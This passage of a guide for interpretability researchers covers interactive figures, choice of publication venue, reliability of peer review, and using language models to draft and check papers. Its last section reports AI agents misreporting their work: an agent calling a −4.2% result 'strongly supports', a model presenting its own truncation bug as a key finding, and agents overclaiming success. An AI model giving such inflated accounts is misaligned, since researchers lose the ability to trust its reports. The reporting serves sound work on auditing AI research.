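Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, also pairs static figures with an interactive one. It argues that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with. The evidence comes from a method called the J-lens, which takes the activity at one place in the model and lists the words that this activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

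The first two figures are static, stylised drawings of the experiments and of the structure the researchers propose. Another gives short lists of words from six prompts. In one of these prompts, the model has noticed a bug in code. The next figure is a version of the interactive display that the researchers used throughout the project.

Its example prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. A table has a cell for each layer at each position in the text, and a reader can hover over a cell to see its top words or "pin" a word to follow its rank across the table. The words "halfway" and "done" rise in rank as the model counts, although neither occurs in the prompt or the answer. The table also includes roughly the first third of the layers, where the words are mostly noise. A static figure would probably have left those layers out, and a reader would not know how selective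 a list of six good readouts is.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post about the same work for general readers, uses simplified pictures and links to a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The demonstration runs on models with public weights, which excludes Claude. Readers can try the method on any text, but for results on Claude they depend on the examples Anthropic chose to publish.

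### The evidence on readers

Interactive figures take a lot of work, so it would be useful to know what readers gain from them. The three relevant studies all come from people who build software for interactive articles, and none is about interpretability.

The broadest synthesis is *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), published in Distill. It collects more than sixty interactive articles and connects their techniques to research on education, journalism and visualisation. It identifies five things such articles can do: connect people with data, make systems playful, prompt readers to reflect, personalise the reading, and reduce the mental load. Several of the underlying findings are well established. For example, people learn better from words and pictures together than from either alone, and students learn more when they explain the material to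 themselves.

These findings fall well short of showing that interactive articles work, because a static paper can also combine words with pictures and ask readers to guess a result before turning the page. Hohman and colleagues concede that few studies have evaluated whole interactive articles. They also cite a *New York Times* report, which found that only a fraction of the newspaper's readers interacted with anything on the page and suggested that designers move away from interactivity. In an interview with Storybench, a site about digital journalism, Hohman described the gain as "a moderate boost in information retention".

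For *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*, Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) added code that tracked what readers did in three interactive articles, promoted the articles on social media and recorded over 50,000 reading sessions. The articles were about tuning a guitar, rhythm in music, and dimensionality reduction, a way of plotting complicated data on a flat page.

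Readers of the guitar article behaved very differently from one another. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) labels their patterns of behavior with names such as "Preview & Read", "Scroll & Bounce" and "Balanced Engagement". The sample is far larger than in most studies of reading, and the readers weren't in a laboratory. But we can't tell from logs of scrolling and clicking whether anyone learned to tune a guitar, or would have learned it just as well from a static page.

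*!nteractivesPub* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a web article that had videos and working demonstrations in the text with a PDF that had the same words and pictures but only linked to the videos and demonstrations. It randomly assigned eight of sixteen adults, recruited online, to each format. After reading, they rated their agreement with three statements, such as "I am not intimidated by the scientific language in journal articles." On a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant that they felt they understood more, web readers averaged 4.24 and PDF readers 3.87. Web readers also opened 66% of the available kinds of material (text, videos and demonstrations), against 39% for PDF readers.

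This is weak evidence for better understanding. The paper reports a statistically significant difference in ratings (*p* < 0.05), but a standard test using the reported spread and eight people per group gives a *p* of about 0.2. The ratings also measure how well people *felt* they understood. Listeners in Lau's experiment with ambiguous phrases greatly overrated their own understanding, and a format that raises confidence might only make this problem worse. Since the PDF readers could reach the same material through links, the study mostly tests whether it helps to put a demonstration on the page. For exploration it probably does, because people are more likely to use something already in front of them.

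These results only partly apply to interpretability. A researcher who wants to build on a paper has more reason to explore its figures than someone who came across a guitar lesson on social media, so a larger share may well interact. Reviewers, who have several papers to get through, may behave more like the guitar readers. Some people in both groups will never click, so key results need to be visible without a click.

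The studies also leave out the main benefit of a feature browser, which is that sceptical readers can open random features and look for errors. They measure whether readers learn, remember or explore more. Nobody has measured how often readers check features this way or how often they find a problem. The share of readers who click is a poor measure of the browser's value, because even if only five people check, one of them may find an error that affects everyone else.

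### Are the best displays made for research?

Andy Matuschak, a designer who works on tools for thinking and learning, objects to designing figures for explanation. He thinks the best representations are the ones people build to do research. This is plausible, because a researcher who uses a display every day will notice when it hides something, while a figure made after the results are in only has to look right.

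Interpretability researchers often publish the tools they work with. The interactive J-lens display and the attribution graph interface both began as research tools, as did a static plot that Ameisen and colleagues used to study addition. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew a square with the first number along one side and the second along the other, and coloured the points where the feature was active. A feature that responds to sums near a particular total appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots. For these sums, the square is a complete description of what the feature does. The researchers needed the plots to work out what they had found, and a newcomer can learn to read them in a minute or two.

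The attribution graph fits his view less well. It is an excellent research tool, but a newcomer who opens one will see a dense tangle of nodes. Lindsey's team had to build a second representation, the diagram with a few labelled boxes, just so other people could follow the argument, and no one would want to do research with that diagram.

Matuschak therefore seems right about where good displays come from, but a display made for experts may still need an explanation. His objection is also a useful warning about effort. Publishing an existing tool takes little work compared with designing one from scratch, and it lets readers see what the researchers saw.

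### What interactive figures cost

Hohman and colleagues write that making an interactive article is more like building a website than writing a blog post. It takes writing, design and programming, and few people are good at all three. Authors also often have to build each diagram from scratch. Anthropic's researchers work in large teams (*Towards Monosemanticity* lists 24 authors and *Circuit Tracing* lists 27), but a graduate student may have only one labmate to help, or nobody.

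Interactive figures need maintenance after publication, because web technology changes and they may stop working within a few years, whereas a PDF from the 1990s still opens. They can also be hard for people with disabilities to use, for example if the figures require a mouse or rely on colours that a screen reader can't describe.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, was delighted that Anthropic published its two 2025 papers as web pages and asked for "More of this please". But conferences still want PDFs, and interactive figures stop working when converted, so authors who need a conference paper also have to make a static version. The !nteractivesPub software makes one by replacing each interactive element with a QR code. Conlen's program Fidyll produces an interactive article, a PDF, slides and a video from one source file.

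A polished interface can also mislead readers. When it shows thousands of features, it looks open, and readers may assume that somebody has checked them all. The authors still chose the model, the text that went through it and often the labels. Even a plain list of ten sentences nearly misled Bolukbasi's team. None of the studies of interactive articles tested whether an attractive figure makes readers more or less critical, which may be the most important thing to know when the figure supports a scientific claim.

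Free software has made the work much easier. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a library for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, and Neuronpedia hosts an interface where anyone can create and explore them in a browser. The Python package *circuit-tracer* computes a graph, opens it in the interface that the original papers used, where the user can view and annotate it, and lets the user change a feature's activity to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. That last function matters most, because a graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention. The package works only with models for which someone has already trained the interpretable stand-in features.

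Other tools help with the page around the figure. Wang and colleagues asked sixteen people to write short texts with embedded demonstrations, once in an editor the researchers had built and once in one like LaTeX, the usual software for scientific papers. Participants rated their workload at 51 out of 100 with the new editor and 68 with the other. But the researchers supplied all the demonstrations ready-made, so the ratings leave out the work of building them, which takes more effort than embedding them.

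### When to make one

A reasonable rule is to make the static figures first and complete the argument without relying on interaction. An interactive figure is then worth adding if the author can name a doubt that readers could settle by choosing what to look at, and if most of the tool already exists, because she built it for her research or because a site like Neuronpedia will host it. If she can't name such a doubt, her time is better spent on the captions.

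The student's readers will wonder whether she picked 300 sarcastic reviews that suited her. Suppose that while debugging she wrote a small web page that colours each word of a review by its value along the sentiment direction. She can load all 300 reviews into it, add the model's answers before and after ablation, and include a button that picks a review at random. That would take her a day or two. If the page breaks in three years, readers can still check the same reviews in a plain spreadsheet.

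Letting visitors type in their own reviews and see the model's output would answer a harder question, because they would soon try the mild irony she never tested. The notebook she is already releasing lets them do this on their own computers. If she built it into an interactive figure, she would have to keep a language model running on a server for as long as anyone reads the paper.

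## Should the finding appear as a blog post, a web article or a conference paper?

The student has a draft, four figures, a notebook and a small web page of sarcastic reviews, and she has to decide where to publish them. Interpretability researchers mainly use three forms. Authors can publish a forum or blog post immediately, and often do so on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked sites popular with people who work on AI safety. A web article takes much longer to make, may include interactive figures, and usually has its own site. A conference paper is a PDF that a committee has accepted on the advice of anonymous reviewers.

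The last column of this table follows the 2027 rules of ICLR, the conference that accepted the grokking paper.

| | Forum post | Web article | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same day | Same day, once somebody has built it | Twelve weeks from deadline to decision |
| Length | No limit | No limit | Nine pages, plus appendices that reviewers need not read |
| Checking | Readers' comments, if any come | Whoever the authors ask | Usually three or four reviewers, whom the authors do not choose |
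| Credit | Little outside the forum | Depends on the institution | Counts towards degrees, jobs and grants |
| Audience | People who already read the forum | People who follow the authors | Researchers across machine learning |
| Permanence | Lasts as long as the site does, and the author can change it | Needs upkeep | A lasting public record |

An author can often use more than one form. ICLR lets authors post a preprint, even during review, and present the work at workshops without proceedings. It refuses only work that another conference or journal has published or accepted, or is considering. The student can therefore post something this week and still submit a paper later. She mainly has to decide which version to put most of her effort into and who will check it.

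She should be careful about submitting a half-finished draft to ICLR for practice. After the decisions, the conference publishes every submission under its authors' names, including the rejected and withdrawn ones, and authors cannot delete them.

### Distill's middle way

From 2017 to 2021, Distill tried to combine the freedom of a web page with the standing of a journal. Its editors believed that explanations, visualisations and interactive articles suffered because people did not see them as "real scientific publications". They reasoned that publishing such work in a proper journal would give its authors academic credit and lead more people to produce it.

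Distill worked much like other journals. According to its guide for authors, an editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was worth reviewing, and outside reviewers then took another one to three months. Distill wanted articles to advance the field's discussion, explain it outstandingly well, and give high-level descriptions that matched their results. It made its reviews of published articles public. Readers could raise objections after publication, and if an author ignored a serious one, Distill could print it in the article's margin.

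Distill's editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. In their farewell (Distill, 2021), they explained that they no longer believed the journal changed how institutions treated unconventional work. In their view, more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even if a journal had published it.

They also decided they had misjudged what was holding authors back. A Distill article often took its authors more than 100 hours and needed somebody good at both science and design. Few people had the time and both skills, and a new journal could not change that.

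Distill's volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, redesigning diagrams and improving the writing, and several of them burned out. Their help often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's foundations. It was also awkward for the editors to champion an author for weeks and then decide whether to reject the article. Some authors offered them co-authorship in return, which was fair recognition for the work but created a conflict of interest, because the editors were also judging the article. Critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, so the editors held back several that they thought readers would have valued.

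The editors cite no survey of hiring committees, so their view of institutions is only an impression. But they had hoped for the opposite result for years, which makes their verdict more believable than the same one from a critic. The conflict between mentoring and judging seems the most general of their reasons, because any venue that helps its authors this much will face it. The burnout may have had more to do with relying on volunteers, and a journal with paid designers might have lasted longer.

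Distill's editors concluded that most authors should publish web articles themselves. They thought the main drawback would be losing a neutral place to publish. When people from several institutions write an article together and it appears on one institution's blog, readers may credit that institution with most of the work. The editors suggested giving such an article its own small website, and they left Distill's template free for anyone to use.

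### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Chris Olah helped draft the announcement that the journal *Distill* was going on hiatus. Five months later, in December 2021, his team at Anthropic started publishing its own research as the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where no outside editor decides what appears.

Anthropic's index lists full papers, shorter pieces with labels such as "a preliminary note", and collections of small items called *Circuits Updates*, of which there were eight in 2024. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting, and says that some of the items will probably never become papers. The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still opens with the same request.

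One item in the April 2024 collection shows why this is useful. In it, the team gives its recipe for training sparse autoencoders, including the learning rate and batch size, and admits that "we haven't ablated every decision". A conference reviewer would probably have asked for those missing experiments, and other groups would have waited months for a recipe they could use immediately. In another item, the team proposes a new training method it had tried only briefly and suggests that someone else might look into it.

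The site has no peer review, but outsiders do check some of the work. The induction heads paper by Olsson and colleagues ends with invited comments from researchers elsewhere, some of whom had replicated parts of it. Others do so without being invited. In October 2024 Anthropic published a preliminary note on crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can compare two models. The forum listing *transformer circuits* includes an open-source replication dated 27 October that year, sooner than any conference could have produced a first review.

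The invited comments are a weaker check than they look, because the authors choose whom to invite and nobody can reject the paper. Anthropic can also count on readers. In April 2024 it estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, and its own team had 17 people. Other researchers will read and test whatever such a team puts online. If the student builds an equally polished website, she may get no readers, and then nobody will check her paper after publication either.

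### The case for peer review, and the case against

In a post about its 2027 submission policies, ICLR explains why it reviews papers. Review helps researchers decide which findings deserve their attention when there are far too many to follow, and the prospect of review pushes authors to make their work more solid. Review also gives non-experts some reason to trust a result, and universities and funders use acceptances to allocate jobs and money.

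The Distill editors accepted most of this case. They added that review can give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it, and can make rival groups engage with each other's criticism. Double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's names, may also be fairer. The student benefits from that more than Anthropic would, because an unknown name costs her nothing with a reviewer who cannot see it. (Reviewers may still have come across her preprint.)

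Distill's editors objected to the burden that formal peer review puts on researchers. They argued that for every paper that could mislead the public, there are thousands read only by the handful of researchers who also have to review them. They also doubted that review catches many errors. In their experience, reviewers put in vastly more effort when a paper mattered to the field and their review counted as a contribution. Informal review also tends to be quicker and more useful, because the authors are in a hurry and the reviewers are helping somebody they know.

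Interpretability research gives some support to these doubts. Reviewers accepted both of the contradictory papers on group operations, and other researchers resolved the contradiction later. Reading a paper carefully often isn't enough to find this kind of problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes an invented audit of a patching study on a medical model. The auditors reproduce the main plots and find the prompts sound. Then they replace the study's measure, the probability of the answer "urgent", with the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", and several components that had looked important no longer do. A reviewer could suspect this from the text but would have to rerun the experiment to confirm it.

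Peer reviewers can catch a missing control or a verb that overstates the result, but they will rarely catch a bug that shifts every activation patch by one token, because few have time to look for one. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) assume three hours per review, a working figure they did not measure.

### How reliable are the decisions?

In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of the papers.

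Disagreeing on 23 papers out of 100 is a lot for a conference that rejects most submissions. If two committees each accept 25 of the 100 and disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is nearly half its list. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again, much as NeurIPS had found in a smaller experiment in 2014. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38 and share only about six. So the decisions were much better than random, but the outcome for a paper near the acceptance threshold depended heavily on which committee reviewed it.

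Conferences have grown a lot since then. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and that this scale makes the review process noisier. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. For 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues counted 40,458 papers with public ratings. In language research, ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 62% more submissions than in January but only 23% more reviewers, so ARR had to give many authors extra papers to review.

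It is less clear whether the reviews have got worse. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, 2026) scored reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review on how much they contained, how easily authors could act on them, and how closely they referred to the paper. They found no consistent decline in the typical review. Their measures, which include a review's length and number of requests, can't show whether its criticisms were correct.

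Arbuzov and colleagues used ratings to estimate how much the reviewers of one paper disagree compared with how much papers differ from one another, then simulated conferences with the same amount of noise. In their simulation, a paper in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027. With new reviewers, only 47% of the papers accepted in 2027 would get in again, compared with 32% under random selection.

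These two results are compatible because reviews can be as long and specific as ever and still fail to separate similar papers. Arbuzov and colleagues also found that, up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. But fewer papers received clearly high ratings, so more were close to the acceptance threshold, where a small difference of opinion decides the outcome. In 2027, most of the further damage came from having fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

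The simulation has limits. It uses first-round ratings, before authors reply, and ICLR will not announce its real decisions for 2027 until 9 December. Arbuzov and colleagues are also arguing for their own new review system. Most importantly for interpretability, they define a paper's "quality" as whatever its reviewers would agree on after many reviews, so a paper whose steering result fools every reviewer would count as good.

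They found that extra reviews would not help much either. Giving each 2027 paper as many reviews as papers got in 2026 would take about fifty more working years of researchers' time and raise the share of accepted papers that deserve their place from 58.5% to 60.8%.

The student should therefore read little into one rejection, and not too much into an acceptance. The written reviews may be more useful to her than the decision, since a good objection is valid whether or not the paper is accepted.

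### Two communities that did not read each other

Where researchers publish also affects whose work they know. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how two groups came to study language model internals separately.

The older group worked in natural language processing (NLP). It had published on interpretability since about 2016, started the popular BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and got its own track at ACL, the main NLP conference, in 2020. The people who called their work "mechanistic interpretability" mostly arrived later, from computer vision or from outside machine learning. They often came because they feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invite-only workshops. Some of them opposed wider publication because it might speed up dangerous AI.

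As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that the newer community was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing old tools and ignoring years of earlier work. For example, Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

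This split nearly affected the student's own write-up. By 2019, NLP researchers had reported that badly designed probes could seem to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones, and had begun to insist on proper baselines. Heap and colleagues gave a similar warning about sparse autoencoders in 2025. The student might have published the 92% without the 66% if her labmate had not suggested trying an untrained model and she had read only forum posts and tutorials whose reading lists start in 2021.

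Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and their evidence for the complaints is a handful of public posts. The newcomers' conference papers drew the same criticism, so posting on forums can't be the only cause. Peer review at a general machine learning conference doesn't guarantee that any reviewer knows the relevant NLP work. But a forum post is easier to miss, and an academic who never sees it can't correct or cite it.

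By 2024 NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers were mixing more. NLP researchers spoke at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and many adopted the name for their own work. The newer mechanistic interpretability group still preferred general machine learning conferences to NLP ones.

### Publishing in more than one form

Nanda finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts. His compromise is to do the science first and fit it to a conference near the end. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he adds that if something done to please reviewers makes the work noticeably worse, authors can undo it before posting their own version online.

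An author who follows this advice may have two slightly different papers in circulation. The student's conference version might open with a paragraph on why monitoring language models matters, while her preprint goes straight to the sarcastic reviews. That is harmless as long as the results and the wording of the claims are the same in both. If she would have to strengthen a claim to get it past reviewers, she should leave it unchanged, even in the conference version.

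A second compromise is to publish the paper with a companion post for the mistakes, hunches and practical tips that a paper leaves out. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this with their study of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit of attention heads that produces the right answer, "Mary".

The conference paper contains the full evidence, including a test in which the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. The LessWrong post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small*, mainly describes what the team learned about doing this kind of research, and most of the experimental detail is in the paper.

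In a comment under the post, a researcher reported testing the circuit again with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps activity between inputs the model should treat alike if the explanation is right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recounts that the new test recovered only fractions of the original effect, and that the researcher warned of "uncertainty in interpreting these numbers".

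Someone who reads only the paper therefore sees the 87% without the challenge to it. The post and its comments include the challenge, but not enough detail for a reader to judge it. The authors could have fixed much of this with one sentence in the preprint pointing to the discussion. In the grokking work, the conference version left out most of the forum version's bold idea about sudden changes in large models.

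A third option is a workshop, where papers are usually shorter and the author can discuss the work with people who know the methods. If the workshop publishes no proceedings, she can still submit the full version to a conference. ICLR has also run a peer-reviewed track for blog posts that explain or re-examine published research. That would suit the student's replication of the sentiment direction, which reviewers at a main conference might find too familiar. She could also submit it to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with no submission deadlines. Its reviewers mainly decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so they are not supposed to reject a correct paper for not being exciting enough.

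She should not turn one investigation into several conference papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announce measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme. Separate papers on the direction, the full stop and sarcasm would look a lot like that, even if her reasons were innocent. One paper with a companion post would let her publish the smaller findings without asking three sets of reviewers to read about the same model.

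### Review that continues after publication

The comment about causal scrubbing was easy to miss, and many similar comments are in chat servers and social media threads that could vanish. As a remedy, Michael Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), where researchers could review a finding at any time after it appears, alongside ordinary peer review.

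Users would post results too small for a paper, such as a replication, a failed extension or one extra ablation. They could question a single plot without reviewing the whole paper. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it, so the platform could warn everyone following the claim if one of these turned out to be false. Over time, users would turn the checks that proved useful into shared guidelines for auditors.

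This could work well for the student's paper. One user might test her direction on mild irony and attach the result to her claim about sarcasm. Another might point out that one of her two models had seen the film reviews during training. Neither would be enough for a paper, but a reader deciding whether to use the probe would want to know both.

The need is real, but the platform has no users yet, as the proposal states. The plan is to attract them by giving each reviewer a public portfolio, as programmers have on GitHub, and by recording who contributed to each result. A portfolio helps only if employers value it, and Distill's editors had counted on similar recognition from institutions and didn't get it. The main conferences already have to make reviewing compulsory, and people who are short of time for those reviews seem unlikely to write others that count for less.

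Attention would probably also be very uneven. Famous papers already attract replications and arguments, while most others get little of either. Even the crosscoder replication of a well-known team's work had drawn only four comments. If a finding has no comments, a visitor can't tell whether readers checked it and found no problems or nobody checked it.

The proposal includes votes, verified experts and estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. These would help filter out spam, but voters may favour popular people, and experts may protect their own methods. A number such as "72% likely" would also look more exact than the evidence behind it. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They treat the scores as suggestions, but readers in a hurry may well rely on them anyway.

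A more modest version, which would list and link to the known replications, corrections and failed extensions of each well-known finding, seems likelier to succeed. It would have made the causal scrubbing comment easier to find, and it needs a few diligent editors instead of a large community. Something close to it already exists. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public list of interpretability tools, papers and replications on Neuronpedia in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Anyone can add to the list, and curators organise it. If researchers use it, that would be some evidence that they want the larger system.

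### Which form for whom

A student who needs publications should make the conference paper her main version, but she doesn't have to start there. The student in the example can post her review "Dreadful. I have only seen it four times." on a forum now, with the model's answers, and see what people object to. A workshop is a good place to show the first full set of results. When she submits to a conference, she can put the preprint and a companion post online the same week.

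She should also plan for rejection. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper right at the acceptance threshold is accepted 40% of the time. If each conference judged the paper independently with the same odds, its chance of acceptance would be 64% after two attempts and 78% after three. Each attempt takes about three months, so a student who must graduate in June can't leave the first submission until spring.

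If one reviewer scores a paper far below the others, that reviewer deserves an especially careful reply. Arbuzov and colleagues found that about half of these low scores rose after the authors replied. When the score rose, 53% of the papers were accepted, compared with 19% when it did not. Better papers may have had better replies, so the reply may not account for the whole difference.

An independent researcher usually needs readers and criticism more than a line on a CV. A forum post with working code is the quickest way to get both, especially if the researcher first sends the draft to two or three people who know the method. The work should also go online as a preprint, because academics outside the forums are more likely to find and cite it there. Before posting either version, the researcher should search the NLP literature from before 2021 for the same idea under another name.

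Conferences have become harder for people with no track record. ICLR now limits each author to one submission on which no author has previously published at a major venue. At ICLR 2026, according to ICLR, about a fifth of submissions had no author who could serve as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Many of these submissions were poor or machine-written, so the figures don't show that reviewers are biased against newcomers, who submit anonymously. Still, a newcomer gets only one attempt a year at ICLR, so it makes sense to use it for finished work. An experienced co-author or an acceptance at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* would remove the limit, but a co-author should be someone who has really contributed to the paper.

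The ICLR organisers complain that AI systems have poor taste in research questions, and refer readers to another conference's post about "slopterpretability". Some conference reviewers will therefore be tired of interpretability work before they open the paper. A specific claim and a strong control on the first page should help.

**A laboratory team** with an established name can publish on its own site and be sure of readers, but it has trouble getting honest criticism. It can invite comments from people who are likely to disagree, including at least one NLP researcher, and publish them in full. It should label preliminary notes as clearly as Anthropic does, because other people will build on them even when they are labelled. If the results come from a private model, the team can repeat the central experiment on a public one and release the code so that outsiders can run it themselves.

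The most important claims are also worth submitting to a conference or journal, even if nobody on the team needs the credit. Anonymous reviewers can say that a famous laboratory's evidence is weak without worrying about their job prospects, which is harder to do under one's own name in such a small field.

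## What can language models do in writing and checking the write-up?

The student has one labmate and a deadline, and much of the remaining work is tedious. She could ask a language model to summarise her notes, draft her paragraphs, suggest a headline claim, or check the claims in her paper against her code. Models do some of these tasks much better than others, and some of their mistakes are much easier for her to notice.

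### Summaries and drafts

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda lists a model's summary as one way to compress a project into a few claims. The summary helps most when the author corrects it. Suppose the student pastes in three months of notes and gets this back:

"The model encodes the sentiment of film reviews in a direction at layer six, and a probe on that direction predicts the sentiment with 92% accuracy. By the middle layers, this information has moved to the full stop."

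The summary leaves out the 66% from the untrained copy and doesn't mention sarcasm, which is her main finding. It also says "encodes", which is a stronger claim than a probe can support. She knows the project well enough to spot these problems in a minute, so the bad summary does little harm. Being annoyed that it omits sarcasm even helps her confirm what she thinks the paper is about.

For writer's block, Nanda suggests giving a model the outline and some relevant papers and asking for a first draft. He tells authors not to copy the draft into the paper. Sometimes it contains a good idea, and sometimes it is bad enough to provoke the author into writing a better draft. Models have improved since he wrote this in 2025, so their drafts may be less likely to provoke authors now. But he also writes that he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up, and an author who pastes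 in even a fluent draft misses that chance to understand the idea better.

Nanda also finds models good at quick literature reviews, though he thinks reading the papers is much better. The student could ask a model for a list of older NLP papers on probes and sentiment, but she then has to open every one. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported 100 hallucinations, such as references to works that don't exist, in papers that NeurIPS had accepted the year before.

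Authors can now give writing advice directly to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files. The *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026), which the researcher Maksym Andriushchenko posted as max-andr, condenses advice from Nanda, Foerster and two other machine learning researchers, Ethan Perez and Jacob Steinhardt. He formatted it as an instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads the file at the start of a session and can then apply the advice to a draft.

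Most of the advice is sensible. An agent that follows it will replace "performance" with "accuracy" and try to delete about a third of the words. But the file also includes advice to limit words like "may" and "can" and to remove hedges in almost all cases. If the agent deletes "can" from the student's headline, the headline will overstate what her ablation shows.

Elsewhere the file includes an instruction to match confidence to the evidence, but an agent polishing one sentence may not have the evidence in its context. The file also omits Nanda's warning against copying a model's draft. The student can add a line telling the agent to leave the verbs and hedges in her claims alone and list any suggested changes separately. She should read that list sceptically, since the models that graded claim wording for Joshi and colleagues often disagreed.

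### Picking out the key finding

She could also give a model all her notes and use it to identify which result matters most. The best recent evidence on this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own employees' work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It then had one attempt, with no human help.

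Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

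The student could have made the same mistake. Her off-by-one bug alone would have put a bright spot on the full stop, and a model summarising her early heat maps might well have called that spot her most interesting result. Nothing in the notes from that week would have shown that the summary was wrong.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models still struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to stay with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to ask a model whether its own draft is good.

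Epoch used a small number of tasks, none of them from interpretability, and its staff decided what counted as good enough. The models also had to work alone, whereas the student can ask for ten headlines and reject nine. That is a much easier use of a model than letting it choose. She might get a good headline that neither she nor her labmate had thought of.

Models also tend to be too positive about their own research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The comparison covers only one technique, but an interpretability study found an even clearer case.

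Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an AI agent repeat ten known interpretability findings. One was Kevin Wang's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Wang's circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for that name, but the agent's kept −4.2%, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

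Bai and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the published conclusion from its training data. Half of the student's paper repeats a published result, so a model asked to write up her ablation may give the conclusion that Tigges and colleagues reached, whatever her own numbers are. As a precaution, she could replace "sentiment" with "property A" in her table before asking the model what the table shows.

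### Checking claims against code

Bai and colleagues caught the −4.2% with a second agent, which they built on top of Claude Code to check research by running it. They tested it on the ten repeated findings, on an AI agent's work on ten open questions they had given it (such as how a model represents sarcasm), and on the code for ten studies by human researchers.

The checking agent, MechEvalAgent, marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a fail. It works in three parts:

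1. **Coherence.** It compares the plan, the code, the recorded results and the report. It checks, for example, whether the conclusions match the results, whether the effects are big enough to matter, and whether the report gives error bars or a statistical test.
2. **Reproducibility.** It runs the code and checks that each part does what the author says. Then a fresh session, which cannot see the report, repeats the experiment from the plan and the code. Another agent compares the new results with the old ones and allows a difference of 5%.
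3. **Generalisability.** It tries the finding on a new model and on new data, with up to three attempts to find something suitable. One example that works is enough for a pass.

Over 90% of the 30 outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures don't measure how many findings are wrong, because the researchers counted an item as failed if any of the checking agent's three runs failed it, and the items include fairly harmless faults, such as repeated code. The AI agents that produced outputs had also fixed many of their errors a few lines further down. The most common coherence failure was missing error bars or tests, which affected every output by an AI agent and four of the ten by people.

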